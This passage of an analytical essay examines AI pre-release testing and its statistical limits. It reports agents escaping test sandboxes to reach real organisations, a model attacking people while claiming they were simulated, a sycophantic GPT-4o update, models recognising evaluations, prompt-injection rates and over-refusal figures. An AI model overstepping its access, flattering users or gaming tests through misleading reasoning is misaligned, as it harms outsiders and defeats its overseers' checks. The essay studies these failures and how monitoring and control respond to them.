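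That estimate is probably too optimistic for real use. It is so close to the 92 percent that OpenAI seems to have assumed users catch nearly every mistake they are shown, and the system card doesn't describe a test of whether they do. In Yan's experiment with everyday actions, people who approved each action stopped about 60 percent of the actions that went too far. If Operator's users did equally well, confirmations would prevent about 55 percent of the mistakes, which would still be worthwhile but a much weaker check than OpenAI describes.

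OpenAI repeated the test when it moved Operator to a newer model that May. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94 percent of cases and in all of the financial transactions. The overall gain was about 12 tasks out of 607 and could be due to chance. The follow-up also measured unnecessary refusals, a drawback of caution. The first Operator had turned down 30 percent of requests it should have accepted, and the new one turned down 13 percent.

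Testing also helped against prompt injection, in which a website or email contains text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. OpenAI collected 31 situations in which such attacks had worked on earlier versions. The attacks worked in 62 percent of them on the model without safeguards and in 23 percent on the released version. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the detection rate of Operator's separate monitoring model from 79 to 99 percent within a day. The 99 percent rate was measured on only 77 attempts, all from OpenAI's own testing sessions, and real attackers will think of others.

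### Safeguards for a danger nobody had confirmed

In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards before it knew whether it needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stricter protections once a model reaches one, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it turned on stricter protections anyway. It had considered them for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided that model didn't need them, but expected that a later one might.

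Requiring more safeguards when a test result is unclear makes that result much less dangerous, because companies are often tempted to treat a lack of proof of a problem as permission to go ahead. The company can remove the safeguards later if further tests show that the model is below the threshold. While in place, the safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions.

Most of the safeguards are automatic. Classifiers scan users' prompts and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related information. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft, and at least one requires human confirmation, since two people must authorize access.

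It is hard to know how much harm these measures have prevented. If nobody builds a weapon with Claude's help, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been useful enough. Anthropic did at least act before any known failure, on a danger where the first failure could be catastrophic.

A safeguard in place at launch can lapse without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that went undetected for eleven months and led the company to raise one of its earlier risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons. If the gap affected the protections from May 2025, they were incomplete during those months.

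### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's tests did much worse in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Automated tests of its abilities and behavior looked good, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experts who had spent time talking to the model were less comfortable, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test and trial results rather than the experts' impressions.

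The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people often enjoy flattery and a trial that measures whether they like a model can count flattery as a success. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse.

OpenAI had also been careless earlier. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. There may have been other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

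In OpenAI's defense, the decision looks easier now than it did then. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers sometimes dislike harmless changes. A company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers what bothered them, which would have been much less damaging than a failed launch.

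OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was out. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. Problems with a model's behavior, including deception and unreliability, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and other results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

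OpenAI was late to add a step in which its own staff must explicitly approve a model's behavior. The only evidence for this step is the company's promise. A launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers had doubts would be much better evidence that the step works.

### What a clean test can rule out

Users noticed the flattery within days, so a suitable test would probably have found it easily. A rare failure can escape even a well-designed test. If a model fails in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is

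(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, we can ask which *p* would produce such a lucky result only 5 percent of the time. The answer is approximately 3/*n*:

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
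| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

So a model could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses. The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

Drug trials can also miss rare harms. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients could still affect one patient in 1,000, and a popular drug may reach millions. That is a good reason to keep collecting reports of harm after approval, even when the trials were careful.

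Rare failures are hard to find. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for security tests in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one.

Anthropic's search missed some transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August, while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as severe as the first four.

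The incidents happened only in tests that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake. Such mistakes were uncommon, so the rate of one in 47,000 doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance. A model with constant internet access could fail far more often.

Testers can get around some of these limits by concentrating on difficult cases. If a set of hard cases causes failures 100 times as often as ordinary use, 3,000 clean runs on it provide about as much evidence as 300,000 ordinary ones. But the multiplier is hard to know, because it depends on how well the testers have guessed what goes wrong.

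A company can also release a product gradually. If 0.1 percent of uses fail, the first 100,000 uses would produce about 100 failures, compared with 10,000 for 10 million uses. OpenAI first offered Operator to a limited group partly for this reason. But gradual release works only if somebody notices the failures, and people harmed by a flattering chatbot may be the least likely to complain about it.

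### Models that recognize a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be wrong if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence about real use, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent.

A model that believes it is in a test could also behave worse, because it might conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. To study this possibility, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recreated the situation in a simulation and examined the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation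 of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case.

The second result makes it hard to dismiss the behavior as an honest mistake about what was real. It also makes the model's stated reasons as doubtful as the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that everything is simulated.

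Good behavior is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum (2026), newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models merely recognized the test. Researchers could run the same model through versions of a test that differ only in how realistic they look, then compare the results with records of real use.

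Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

### When the tests caused the incidents

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards and give it a realistic task to measure how dangerous it could be. This is sensible, but it means the least restricted version of a new model runs before anyone knows what it can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that AI agents had acted outside the limits of their tests and affected real organizations.

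OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, agents taking a security test escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that models had escaped before and that the company had tried to patch each gap. The employee also said that OpenAI carefully monitored the agents its staff used for work, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

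OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, although no law required it to. It later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth later. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: a tendency to rationalize and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier safety reports. It therefore had evidence of how its models might misbehave, but had not made sure they couldn't do damage during a test.

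AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. On July 28 it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. AISI believes no real-world harm resulted.

This failure was common enough that a small test would probably have revealed it. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. AISI had not expected behavior of this severity, had not told the agents to stay off the open internet, and had no monitoring designed to watch them as they worked. The tasks were also nearly impossible, which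 may have pushed the agents to look for other ways to succeed.

### The monitoring that followed

All three organizations then added checks to their testing. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring tools, which should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically.

This is a better design than an alarm that somebody can ignore, because the agent stops if nobody responds. But 30 minutes is a long time for software. The agent at PocketOS deleted a company's data in nine seconds. Without waiting for a person to respond, Anthropic's new tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts someone. That suits fast failures better, though it relies on software to recognize the attempt.

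Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The transfers began in April, so the incidents disclosed in July can't have been the only reason for them.

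In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

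AISI concluded that testers should have to justify internet access for each test, that a person or system should watch the agents and block them in real time, and that test designers should assume a capable model may exceed its instructions. AISI (2026) says it has since improved its security, isolation and monitoring.

These test failures affected outsiders, as Uber's did, so the new monitoring belongs under "added late."

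OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July and announced new security measures on August 18. Despite these measures, another agent under test reached the internet without permission on September 20. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions and stopped training its most advanced models again.

One known escape in the month after the new measures could still be an improvement on the dozens before them, but we can't tell without knowing how many agents OpenAI was running. There may also have been other escapes. Transluce, an outside research firm, said it had found evidence of a possible second incident that weekend. In one useful change to its response, OpenAI said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and having people try to break the system again.

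Isolating a test more strictly makes it safer but can make it less informative. An agent without internet access can't show what it would do online, and an obviously artificial setting may be easier to recognize as a test. Strict isolation still seems justified for the most dangerous abilities, because testers can simulate much of the internet but can't undo an attack on a real company. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants and whom Booth interviewed, points out that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. AI companies have mostly relied on software barriers.

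### Low risk because of limited ability

It matters who judges the results of testing. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk from its models and has asked METR to review parts of them. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

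That is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about their successors. One of OpenAI's tests of Operator shows how quickly this kind of safety can disappear. The agent was asked to find and copy part of a virus's genetic sequence. It reached the right web page in all ten attempts but got the letters wrong every time. OpenAI fairly rated the risk as low, but the agent failed because it misread the screen, and a model that reads screens better would succeed at the task.

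Anthropic's risk ratings have risen, as expected. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible," as quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By August 2026 it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The same blog notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high to be told apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, but considered it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

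The October review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much more access to non-public data. An outside reviewer is still better placed than the company to doubt a convenient result, which OpenAI failed to do with its flattering update.

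Reviewing a model only just before public release can also be too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and companies use new models for their own engineering work before they sell them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that for risks from misalignment, assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing a model once, at its public release. Periodic assessments would cover models in training and internal use, and would let reviewers regularly check whether the safeguards from the previous assessment still work.
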